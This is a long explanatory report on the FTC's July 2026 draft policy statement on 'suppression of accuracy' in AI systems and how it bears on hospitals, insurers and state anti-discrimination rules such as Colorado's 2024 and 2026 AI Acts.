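# The FTC's 2026 draft statement on AI accuracy and state anti-discrimination rules in health care and insurance

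## What the FTC proposed in July 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer-protection law and polices competition between businesses. In July 2026 it proposed the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* ("the draft"), which explains how it interprets consumer-protection law for artificial intelligence. The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving people if it steers an AI system away from the accuracy they expect without disclosing it. Steering means designing or adjusting a system so that its outputs serve an aim other than the one users asked for or would expect.

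The FTC applies its theory "even if the deceptive steering is done in an effort to comply" with state law, according to a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). This creates a problem for hospitals and insurers because several states prohibit AI from discriminating when companies use it in patient care, in decisions about what a health plan will pay for, or in underwriting, which is an insurer's decision whether to cover an applicant and on what terms. Obeying such a rule can mean changing a model's output. A company that does this without disclosing it may comply with state law but, on the FTC's reading, violate federal law.

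### Section 5 and the weight of a policy statement

The FTC's main consumer-protection power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is unfair, roughly, if it causes consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1984, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Under that test, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that bears on what the consumer decides to do.

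A company can deceive consumers without making a false statement. Hall Render's *FTC Proposes Section 5 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) explains that the FTC considers the overall impression left by advertising, product design and disclosures. The draft statement relies only on deception, not unfairness.

The FTC already works on both AI and health care. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, cites the case of DoNotPay, which sold an AI-powered "robot lawyer" and came under an FTC order in January 2025 over its claims about what the product could do. On 5 October the FTC (2026) announced letters warning hospitals against deceptive pricing. In cases like DoNotPay's the agency objected to claims about how well a product worked, whereas the draft concerns what a company designed its system to aim at, which is harder to see from outside.

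A policy statement explains how an agency reads a law, and it is not binding. A company can violate only the statute that the agency is interpreting, and the FTC would still have to show in an actual case that Section 5 covers what the company did. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy think tank, wrote in March, before the draft appeared, that guidance documents create no obligations for anyone outside the executive branch, including state governments. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue and describes it as curious that the FTC asked for public comment on one at all. It still advises clients to review their AI tools and disclosures, because the draft indicates the agency's priorities.

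### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

State rules against discrimination can aim at two different things, and the draft is much easier to follow with the difference in hand.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. In medicine, for example, a formula that estimates kidney function contained an adjustment for Black patients, which made them look healthier than they may have been. The ACLU (2025) cites an October 2020 study which found that, without the adjustment, nearly a third of Black patients would move into a more severe category of kidney disease. Disparate treatment can be routine in insurance. According to Government Technology, the American Academy of Actuaries called sex and disability status "key risk criteria" in traditional life insurance underwriting, and asked Colorado's regulators to clarify when using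 them would count as unfair discrimination.

Disparate impact is the harm that a neutral-looking practice does to one protected group more than to others, whether or not anyone intended it. The standard health example is a program that picked patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost, using cost as a proxy, or stand-in, for illness. Black patients, who face more poverty, often spend less on care than white patients do, so the program rated many of them as healthier than they were. This could happen without race appearing anywhere in the calculation. Fierce Healthcare's *FTC issues warning using biased AI could violate consumer protection laws* gives the researchers' estimate that this bias cut the number of Black patients picked for extra care by more than half.

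Car insurance is a parallel case. InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* describes an older review in which drivers with excellent credit paid an average of $592.11 a year for basic cover. Drivers with poor credit paid $1,019.59 for the same cover, 72% more, even with a perfect driving record. An insurer that prices this way treats everyone with the same credit record alike, but if poor credit is more common in one racial group than in another, that group pays more on average. This is called disparate impact.

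In the draft, the FTC worries mostly about liability for disparate impact. According to PPC Land's summary, the agency thinks a law against "algorithmic discrimination" could push developers to distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for statistically uneven results between groups. That concern may not fit the examples above well. In the kidney formula, the race adjustment was itself the problem, and removing it changes the outputs for many patients. In the extra-care program, the model may have predicted cost quite well and illness badly, so whether a correction would "suppress accuracy" depends on whether the hospital thought it was buying a prediction of cost or of illness.

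In 2021, the FTC's own staff used the extra-care study to argue for corrections. Elisa Jillson of the FTC cited it in a blog post, which the Fierce Healthcare report covered, and told businesses to test their algorithms for discrimination before using them and periodically afterwards. She warned that selling or using a biased system could itself break the law. The 2026 draft does not flatly contradict this advice, since a company could test its model, correct it and tell its users. But the focus of the agency's warnings has clearly moved from bias that companies leave in to corrections that they do not disclose.

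### From the executive order to the close of comments

President Trump ordered the draft. His administration had first wanted Congress to stop the states from enforcing their own AI rules. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such enforcement from a bill, and an attempt to put the moratorium into a defense spending bill also failed. Moriarty, a critic of the draft and a privacy lawyer who advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC, recounts this history in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026).

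On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. In section 7, he gave the FTC 90 days to publish a policy statement explaining when the FTC Act's ban on deception preempts, or displaces, "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". This wording takes for granted that some states have such laws and that a ban on deception can displace them.

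The order singled out Colorado. According to the White House, the state's 2024 AI Act forced companies to build ideological bias into their models. Moriarty notes that the Act did not expressly require this, though it did call for measures against algorithmic discrimination.

The 90 days ended on 11 March 2026 without the FTC publishing a statement. Two months later, on 14 May, Colorado repealed and replaced the law in question. Moriarty reports that some observers concluded the agency and the White House had quietly dropped the idea because of the repeal. The repeal might explain why people expected no statement by June, but it came too late to explain why the FTC missed the March deadline.

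The FTC released the draft on 1 July 2026, by a vote of 2-0. Both commissioners were Republicans, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), and the commission had no Democratic members who might have written a dissent. The draft appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, at volume 91, page 41638, which is why Hall Render and some other firms give that as its date. Comments closed on 31 July.

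The FTC's (2026) announcement focused mainly on ideology. Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Reporters quickly saw that the theory was broader. Rozen and Godoy's Reuters article, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026), also opened with ideology but then turned to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes a company can deceive its customers even when its other goal is to comply with anti-discrimination law, a reading that could cover a hospital with no political agenda.

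### Where the draft stood in December 2026

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including Colorado's, asked for a revised policy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations wanted the FTC to withdraw the draft. The National Consumer Law Center also wanted it withdrawn, and argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the agency has the relationship between bias and accuracy backwards.

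The proposal drew criticism from libertarians as well as the left. CyberScoop quotes scholars at the Cato Institute who think the FTC has confused ideological bias in a model with factual deception in its marketing. America First Legal, a conservative group, instead urged the agency to adopt the policy "in full". Perhaps the most useful comment for hospitals and insurers came from two members of Congress, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Michael Lawler. They accepted that companies must not falsify facts for the sake of fairness, and asked how the FTC would ensure that the final policy still permits work to prevent discrimination.

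At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's draft as a proposed policy statement with no effective date, and no final version appears to have come out as of early December. The FTC may still adopt the draft, rewrite it or let it lapse. The draft binds no one, and adopting it would not change that, because a final policy statement is only the agency's public explanation of how it reads the law. Section 5 of the FTC Act is already in force, so the FTC could bring a case on the draft's theory without finalizing the draft.

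### What commentators made of it for health care and insurance

Most commentary on the draft is about chatbots and the companies that build them. In August 2026 Paubox, a company that sells secure email to health care providers, published an unsigned post about what the draft could mean for health care. Paubox says providers now rely on AI for clinical documentation, patient communication and decision support, where biased outputs put patient safety and civil rights at risk. It warns that if a federal standard displaced state bias-audit requirements "like Colorado's" and nothing clear replaced them, health care organizations could end up with less oversight of how these systems handle sensitive characteristics. The post does not mention insurance underwriting.

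Paubox's Colorado example is weak. Paubox says the state's Act requires risk assessments, transparency disclosures and bias audits before a company can release a model. This list matches one in CyberScoop's report and very likely comes from it. But the 2024 Act had been repealed by August. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that the rules at the center of the dispute were already repealed, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the replacement, SB 26-189, as a scaled-back law. PPC Land describes SB 26-189 as a set of disclosure duties and consumer rights that take effect on 1 January 2027, and mentions no bias audit. "Bias audits" seems to be a loose description of the repealed Act. Colorado was the only example Paubox gave for its worry, although the worry could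 still apply to other states' rules.

In an analysis published on 31 July, the law firm Hall Render suggests that health systems check whether their descriptions of AI tools to clinicians, staff and patients match what the tools do. These include tools for triage, documentation and diagnostic support in radiology. The firm also suggests that hospitals ask suppliers about any filtering or steering of outputs, and write protection against "impermissible steering" into contracts. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how the FTC would distinguish such steering from a legitimate safety or compliance measure.

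Insurance has had much less attention. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) touches on underwriting, but only by financial firms. The gap is strange because underwriting models sort people by predicted risk, and state insurance regulators have been writing rules about them for years.

### A correction that nobody hears about

Suppose a hospital uses a model like the one in the extra-care study. A state rule forbids discrimination in patient care, so the hospital has the model adjusted, and more Black patients reach the top of the list. The nurses using the list see the same screen as before, and the supplier still promises accurate predictions in its brochure. Or suppose a car insurer stops using credit records in its pricing model because a state regulator treats them as a proxy for race. Some premiums rise and others fall, but customers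 don't learn why.

According to Sheppard Mullin, a law firm whose analysis is the subject of PYMNTS's *FTC Puts AI Developers at Center of Regulatory Crossfire*, developers risk a federal deception claim if they adjust a model's outputs and state enforcement if they refuse. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) warns that, if the FTC adopts the draft, the exposure would extend to customers who fine-tune a model and put it to use, which may include the hospital and the insurer. Yet both companies did what their state required, and it is quite possible that both models now do their jobs better, so it is not clear that either company has deceived anyone.

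## How the draft treats a bias correction as deception

A bias correction counts as deception under the FTC's argument only if five things are true. AI companies must have told people, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best possible output, and people must rely on this. The company must have steered its system toward some other aim without saying so. The difference must matter to people's decisions, and the company's reason for steering must not excuse it. The argument is fairly easy to accept for a chatbot that gives slanted answers about history, but harder to accept for a system that ranks patients for a hospital.

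### The promise

According to Steptoe, the FTC thinks AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems produce the best output reasonably achievable given technological constraints. The agency doesn't need a company to have promised that its system is always right, which hardly any do.

The FTC quotes advertising as evidence of explicit claims. PPC Land lists Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", similar language from OpenAI about ChatGPT, and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC also infers an implicit claim from AI's role as a problem-solving tool. People use such a tool to get a problem solved, so a company that sells one implies that the tool will try to solve it.

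For hospitals and insurers, the implicit promise matters much more than the slogans. A slogan is a promise only by the company that used it, and these three companies all make general-purpose chatbots. But if merely selling an AI tool implies a promise of accuracy, a supplier of hospital software has made that promise too, even if it never mentions accuracy in its brochure.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

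To show that people rely on the promise, the FTC says they have learned to "trust" AI on education, health, finance and personal relationships. It also says, in a sentence Steptoe quotes, that an AI developer found consumers accept outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time".

The FTC took this number second-hand. PPC Land traces it to a Forbes column that cited research by Anthropic, but makes a different claim from the FTC's, that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking. Someone who checks one answer in twenty counts as a checker in PPC Land's version but barely changes the FTC's figure.

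The research is probably Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, although neither account of the citation names it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, the company analyzed nearly 10,000 anonymized conversations with Claude from January 2026 for behaviors such as clarifying a goal, giving examples or checking a fact. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. In those conversations, people gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts.

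If this is the source, it's weaker evidence than the FTC's sentence suggests. An analysis of conversations can only detect checks that people make in the conversation, so it would miss someone who reads Claude's answer and then phones a pharmacist. Some people also had nothing to check, such as someone who asked for a birthday poem. More importantly, the FTC needs to know what people believe about how the system was designed, and the figure only measures what they do. People might skip checking because they trust the developer's aims, or because the answer didn't matter much to them.

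The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank that supports the FTC's approach, offers more evidence that people depend on AI answers. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites Pew research and click-through data, names medical decision-making as one of the uses, and argues that as AI increasingly stands between Americans and information, the integrity of these systems "becomes a consumer protection issue". This evidence helps the FTC's case against a chatbot company but has little bearing on a nurse working from a ranked list or a driver whose premium came from a model she has never heard of.

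### Steering, and why hallucinations don't count

The FTC's main example of steering is a company that secretly trains its model to put "ideologically motivated distortions" into answers to factual questions, to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. PPC Land describes this as a company replacing a correct answer with another because of its own agenda. If the company also advertises its model as accurate, it's easy to see why the FTC would call this deceptive.

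The agency then applies the same idea to companies that obey state law. In passages quoted by Steptoe, it says that a company can be "pressured by state law to alter its technology's outputs", and reads Colorado's Act as requiring companies to avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts, even impacts that would arise only from a customer's foreseeable use of the output. The FTC also lists public pressure over politically sensitive answers and the developer's own policy preferences as possible motives for altering outputs.

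Nearly all of the draft's examples are hypothetical. BCLP found only one real enforcement case among them, which concerned a company's misleading claims that its conversational AI could replace humans. That case involved overstated performance and no hidden aim.

The FTC leaves out hallucinations, which are false answers that a model gives as if they were true, because of how the promise is worded. A company that promised the best output achievable within technical limits breaks that promise if it trains a model to give a different answer when the model could have given a better one, but not if those limits cause the model to get the answer wrong. Spencer Fane (2026) adds that a company could still deceive people by overstating how rarely its system makes mistakes.

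This exclusion has an awkward result in health care. Suppose a hospital's model underestimates how ill Black patients are, and nobody has noticed. Its errors look like a technical limitation, so the FTC's theory doesn't seem to cover them. But if the hospital tests the model, finds the problem and fixes it, the fix is a deliberate design choice, which is what the FTC is looking for.

But the distinction between a limitation and a choice isn't that clear, and Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, criticizes it in its comment to the agency. In the extra-care program, somebody chose to predict cost. If the hospital expected a ranking by illness, predicting cost without saying so was already an undisclosed aim, and by the FTC's own logic the uncorrected model might be the deceptive one.

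### Materiality and motive

The gap between what a company promised and what it delivered must also be material. According to Free Press, the FTC need not prove that any particular customer was fooled. Materiality may not be hard to show with a chatbot. Someone who asks about a drug interaction and learns that the developer tuned the answer to serve a political goal would probably switch to a different chatbot.

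The FTC uses the 90% figure here too, arguing that undisclosed steering is more serious if people rarely check. That is a reasonable point about harm, but it doesn't show that people would have chosen differently if they had known about the steering, which is the test for materiality.

The FTC's position is that a company's motive makes no difference, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reads the draft the same way. This makes sense from the customer's side, because a misleading claim misleads just as much when the seller was obeying a state law. The FTC does care whether the company changed the outputs on purpose, since hallucinations would otherwise count, but it doesn't care why. However, disregarding motive only removes an excuse. Obeying a state law can't make a company's conduct deceptive if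 the company never misled anyone.

### The argument applied to a hospital

Health care barely features in the draft. Steptoe reports that the FTC lists health among the subjects on which people trust AI, and PPC Land reports the same of medical questions. Neither reports that the draft mentions hospitals, insurers or underwriting. Law firms and other commentators connected the draft to those subjects.

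Suppose the extra-care program's supplier adjusts it to reduce the racial gap because a state rule forbids discrimination in patient care.

Whether retuning a tool to find the sickest patients breaks the supplier's promise depends on what the supplier said. It does if the tool was sold as a way to find the patients who will cost the most. If the supplier sold it as a way to find those who most need help, the retuned tool keeps the promise better than the original did. If the supplier said nothing specific, the FTC has to rely on the implied promise of the "best" output, which means little until someone specifies what the output should be best at.

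The case for reliance is weak, at least for patients, because most of them don't know the list exists. The hospital relies on the supplier, and the nurses rely on the list. But if the hospital asked for the retuning, the supplier hasn't misled it. The 90% figure isn't evidence of reliance here, because it seems to describe people chatting with Claude.

Whether the retuning counts as steering depends on how the supplier does it. The supplier could train the model to predict illness instead of cost, which would narrow the gap without using race. Or it could keep predicting cost and add points to every Black patient's score until the gap closed. Adding points by race is much closer to what the FTC means by steering, and it also raises the problem of disparate treatment. But if Black patients' old scores were too low by about the amount added, the adjusted scores might still track illness better.

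Materiality is probably the weakest part of the case. A hospital that learned of the correction might well want the tool more. Places in the program are limited, so some patients will drop off the list. That is a real loss, but they never chose the tool and had no decision that better information could have changed. The FTC could more easily show materiality for a driver whose premium rose because her insurer stopped using credit records, since she could have shopped elsewhere. But it would still have to identify a promise, and an insurer that quotes a price doesn't usually claim that the price is the most accurate possible estimate of her risk.

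The state rule wouldn't excuse the supplier's deception, if there were any. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) quotes the draft as targeting a "worse output in service of another objective". The FTC's best health care case would be a supplier that advertises accurate cost predictions, adjusts them by race in a way that makes them less accurate, and sells them to a hospital that doesn't know about the adjustment. Such a supplier may exist, but that case is very different from a hospital fixing a bad proxy.

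### Why the FTC sees fairness as an unexpected aim

The FTC treats the avoidance of disparate impact as an aim that users neither asked for nor expect, though a hospital might reasonably expect its software not to discriminate and be alarmed to learn that it did. In its July announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to "advance the state's ideological objectives". Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) identifies equity as one of the undisclosed aims at issue, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law points to the draft's phrase "so-called 'equity'". The agency apparently sees these corrections as a political program added to the product.

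This view goes back to an executive order President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". He argued that liability for disparate impact almost forces businesses to "consider race and engage in racial balancing", and told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Spencer Fane reports that the draft refers to an order on disparate impact and fair lending, which seems to be this one, and appears to apply similar legal conclusions to AI.

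On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after the draft, the FTC adopted a final statement of its own reasoning, the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The FTC will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, or discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

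The July argument depends on a premise in the August statement. The FTC says almost any policy affects different groups differently, so a company can never be sure it is safe from a disparate-impact claim. It sees "only one reliable way" for a company to protect itself, which is to balance outcomes by race and every other protected trait. If that is right, any company that obeys a disparate-impact rule is moving its decisions away from merit, and a customer who wanted to find the best applicant or the sickest patient gets a different result.

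The extra-care program is a counterexample, because predicting illness instead of cost narrows the gap without balancing by race. The FTC's statement contains another. It cites a June 2026 Justice Department opinion on employment law, which proposes limits that could keep disparate-impact liability constitutional. One would require the person suing to offer an alternative that serves the employer's legitimate goals "just as well". Under that limit, a company would have to change its model only if an equally good one was available, so it would lose no accuracy by complying.

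The FTC answers that such defenses offer little protection in practice and that nervous companies balance by race anyway. It supports this claim about company behavior mostly with separate judicial opinions and law-review articles. The claim may be true of some employers, but the agency would need to show that it holds for hospitals and insurers.

Much of the August statement concerns the agency's own powers. In October 2022 a majority of its commissioners claimed for the first time that discrimination was "unfair" under Section 5, in a case against the car dealer Passport Automotive. They brought a similar claim against another dealer, Coulter, in 2024. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the theory. The FTC quotes Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, who objected that if the theory were right, Congress had banned discrimination more sweepingly in 1938 than in any other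 law, and nobody had noticed for 84 years. Consumer Finance Monitor considers the reversal on Section 5 especially noteworthy, though the agency gave it less prominence than the end of disparate-impact claims.

The change doesn't exempt hospitals or insurers from other laws. In a footnote, the FTC says its August statement displaces no federal, state or local law, but warns that obeying those laws won't necessarily prevent an FTC case. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) notes that disparate impact remains in Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, and in other statutes that no agency can repeal. But according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026), the Justice Department and the federal agencies for consumer finance and housing have also rejected or stepped back from the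 theory. That leaves more of the enforcement to the states, whose rules the July draft calls into question.

The August statement also gives critics of the draft a useful argument. In it, the FTC insists that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a sweeping new power under an old statute, especially a power that would shift the balance between federal and state authority. Critics could make the same objection to the FTC's use of a ban on deceptive marketing against state discrimination law, and the ACLU (2026) does call the draft an unprecedented use of the deception power with no legal support. The FTC can reply that its authority over false marketing claims is old and undisputed, which is a good reply when it sues a company over its advertising but less convincing when it tells a state that federal law overrides the state's own.

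### Three objections

Moriarty distinguishes between a company's claims about its model, which deception law covers, and the statements the model generates. A chatbot's slanted answer about history isn't an advertisement for the chatbot, even if it is wrong, so on this view the FTC should not judge whether the answer is true.

The FTC can accept this and keep most of its theory. It can treat the advertising as the claim and the model's answers as evidence that the claim was false, just as a road test can be evidence against a carmaker's mileage figures. It has brought AI cases on this basis before. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by TechFreedom, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and cites several of these cases. In one, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to advertise its facial-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The problem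 in that case was possible bias, not a correction for it. But if a case rests on advertising, a supplier that states exactly what its model predicts, and sticks to it, faces little legal risk.

A different objection comes from one of the FTC's own decisions. International Harvester made gasoline tractors that could spurt hot fuel when a driver opened the tank, and it failed to warn customers adequately. In 1984 the FTC held that this failure was unfair but declined to call it deceptive. The agency reasoned that buyers can be wrong about countless things a seller never mentioned, and it preferred to judge pure omissions under the unfairness test rather than treat them all as deception. The July draft relies only on deception, so a company that said nothing about its model's aims could cite this decision.

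The FTC's best response is that AI companies do make claims about their products. A company that advertises accuracy but leaves out the steering has told a half-truth, which the law of deception still covers under the International Harvester decision. Under that decision, silence can also be deceptive if it implies something false, such as that a product is fit for its ordinary use. This is probably why the FTC emphasizes AI's role as a problem-solving tool so heavily. The response works against a supplier that advertised its product, but it works badly for patients, who saw no advertising, bought nothing from the supplier and may not know that the software exists. To protect them, the FTC would probably need to argue unfairness, which would require weighing the harm to patients who moved down the list against the benefit to those who moved up.

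The law firm ZwillGen says the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems, since no model starts out accurate and is then distorted by tuning. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, likewise argue that there is no "unaltered" model to go back to. Developers choose the training data, decide which answers to reward and set limits on what the system will discuss. If all of these choices count as steering, every AI company is doing it. PPC Land notes that the FTC doesn't say precisely where routine safety tuning ends and prohibited steering begins.

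The FTC doesn't strictly need an untouched model as a baseline, because it can compare the aim a company advertised with the aim it trained for. If two developers promise true answers, and one rewards them in training while the other rewards flattering answers, both have tuned their models but only the second has broken its promise. However, this comparison requires a clear aim, and many questions that people ask a chatbot don't have one.

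This objection is weaker in health care than it is for chatbots, because a hospital can compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients and measure whether a correction made the predictions better or worse. The NCLC and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argue that bias is often itself the inaccuracy, and a hospital can test whether that is true of a given model.

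## Colorado's AI Act, the state law the draft names

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act is the draft's main example of a state law that could push a company into secret steering. The 2024 version required companies to take reasonable care that their AI did not discriminate, but the version that replaced it in May 2026 dropped that duty. Neither version explicitly requires anyone to change a model's outputs. The 2026 version also exempts most hospitals and insurers from its main duties, but it leaves them and their suppliers open to discrimination suits, and the FTC now objects to this liability.

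### The 2024 Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 with reservations on 17 May 2024, according to Manatt's *CO Enacts “High-Risk” AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers*. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

Colorado's AI Act was built around "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from using an AI system and disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The definition covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. But on the most natural reading of "unlawful", an uneven result counted only if some other law already prohibited it.

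The Act applied to developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and to deployers, who use them. Its main duties concerned "high-risk" systems, which made consequential decisions about people or were a substantial factor in making them. Consequential decisions included those about health care and insurance.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the Act's more specific requirements. For a deployer, these included a risk-management program, an impact assessment at least once a year, and a yearly review to check that the system was not causing algorithmic discrimination.

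### What the 2026 Act kept and dropped

None of this took effect. Arnold & Porter recount that efforts to amend the Act stalled in 2025, and a special session in August only delayed its effective date to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group that included technology companies, consumer advocates and hospitals, and its proposal became the basis for SB 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that sponsors introduced it on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34-1, the House passed it 57-6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

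The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning any technology that computes a prediction, ranking, score or similar output from personal data to help decide something about a person. This includes scoring formulas that few people would call AI. However, the technology must "materially influence" the decision, so its output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, considers this a higher threshold than the 2024 one, which required only that an output be capable of altering the outcome.

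| | 2024 Act (SB 24-205) | 2026 Act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027, for decisions made from that date |
| Decisions covered | Education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same fields without legal services |
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | No such duty |
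| Risk program, impact assessment, yearly review | Deployers | No such duty |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | No such duty |
| Documents for customers | Uses, limits, training data, and how the developer tested for and reduced discrimination | Uses, limits, training data, instructions, and notice of material updates |
| Notice before a decision | Deployers | Deployers, who may use a prominent public notice |
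| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's role, type and source of data | The technology's role, within 30 days, with more detail on request |
| Correction and review | Correction of data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for at least three years |

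Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a problem first.

The notice of material updates bears directly on the FTC's theory. A developer must notify its customers of changes to "risk mitigation" and of any change, including to the model's parameters, that is likely to materially affect the outputs in the product's intended use. A bias correction that reorders a list of people would almost certainly qualify. Where this duty applies, regardless of the FTC's view, a developer that corrects its model without telling its customers is breaking Colorado's law.

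### Hospitals, clinicians and insurers

Both Acts cover health care and insurance decisions, and the 2026 Act specifically lists underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims handling. But many of the organizations that make these decisions don't have to follow its main rules.

The health care exemption depends on whether an organization is a "covered entity" under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. Covered entities are health plans, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and providers that bill electronically, which include most hospitals and clinicians. In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly exempted them only for AI recommendations that a provider had to take action to implement and that were "not considered to be high risk". This exemption had little effect because the Act's main duties applied only to high-risk systems.

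The 2026 exemption is far wider. It frees covered entities from sections 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1706, which contain nearly all of the Act's duties. It also applies to business associates, the companies that handle patient data for covered entities, when they are serving those entities. Medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees have their own exemption.

An exempt covered entity must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and must disclose more if the technology helps decide who qualifies for financial assistance. The exemption doesn't cover hiring, and health care providers qualify only if they operate from a location in Colorado. A telehealth company working entirely from another state would have to follow the full Act for its Colorado patients.

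Both Acts treat an insurer as compliant, rather than exempt, if it is subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurers' use of external consumer data and algorithms. The 2024 Act gave the same treatment to developers whose systems those insurers used. The 2026 Act mentions only insurers and their affiliates, so an independent company that sells an underwriting model to a life insurer now appears to have a developer's duties. A health insurer can also rely on its status as a health plan, which makes it a covered entity under HIPAA.

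### Liability for a customer's decision

The health care exemption stops at section 6-1-1706, so section 6-1-1707 still applies. Under that section, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in a suit alleging unlawful discrimination under state law, if covered technology materially influenced the decision. The court assigns each of them its share of the fault. A developer is liable only if its customer used the product in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The section also voids any contract term that protects a company from liability for its own discriminatory use of the technology, but the company may still buy insurance.

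The exemption covers section 6-1-1701, which defines "deployer" and "developer", so a hospital could argue that it isn't a deployer for the purposes of section 6-1-1707 either. This probably wouldn't help the hospital much, since a patient could still sue under the older discrimination law. An insurer that counts as compliant could also face such suits, because compliance with the Act is no defense to a claim under other laws.

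The FTC believes section 6-1-1707 pressures developers to alter their models' outputs. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC acknowledges in the draft that Colorado changed its law but argues that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", citing the liability provisions as the source of that pressure. The reasoning seems to be that a developer may quietly even out its model's results if it might share liability for decisions that only its customers control.

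The FTC is right that a developer can be liable for a decision its customer made. It is less clear whether this liability is new. In its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly describes the section as allocating fault in discrimination suits "under existing law", and the Act creates no new private right to sue. But civil-rights laws usually apply to employers, landlords and businesses that serve the public, and a software supplier may be none of these. Because the section names developers, a plaintiff could argue that it extends those laws to them. A developer would reply that the section only divides existing liability.

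The limit on contracts is better evidence for the FTC's view. Without it, a supplier with enough bargaining power might have made the hospital cover all of the supplier's losses from discrimination claims. A supplier that has to pay for its share of the fault has more reason to check its model's results, and perhaps to change them. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, tells companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of the limit.

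### Whether either Act requires a different output

The 2024 Act came fairly close to requiring changes to AI models. A deployer, such as a hospital, had to mitigate the risk of algorithmic discrimination and make sure each year that its system wasn't causing any. A hospital that found a problem could have stopped using the model or had a nurse check every result, but the obvious response was to get the model changed. The FTC's reading was fair to that extent.

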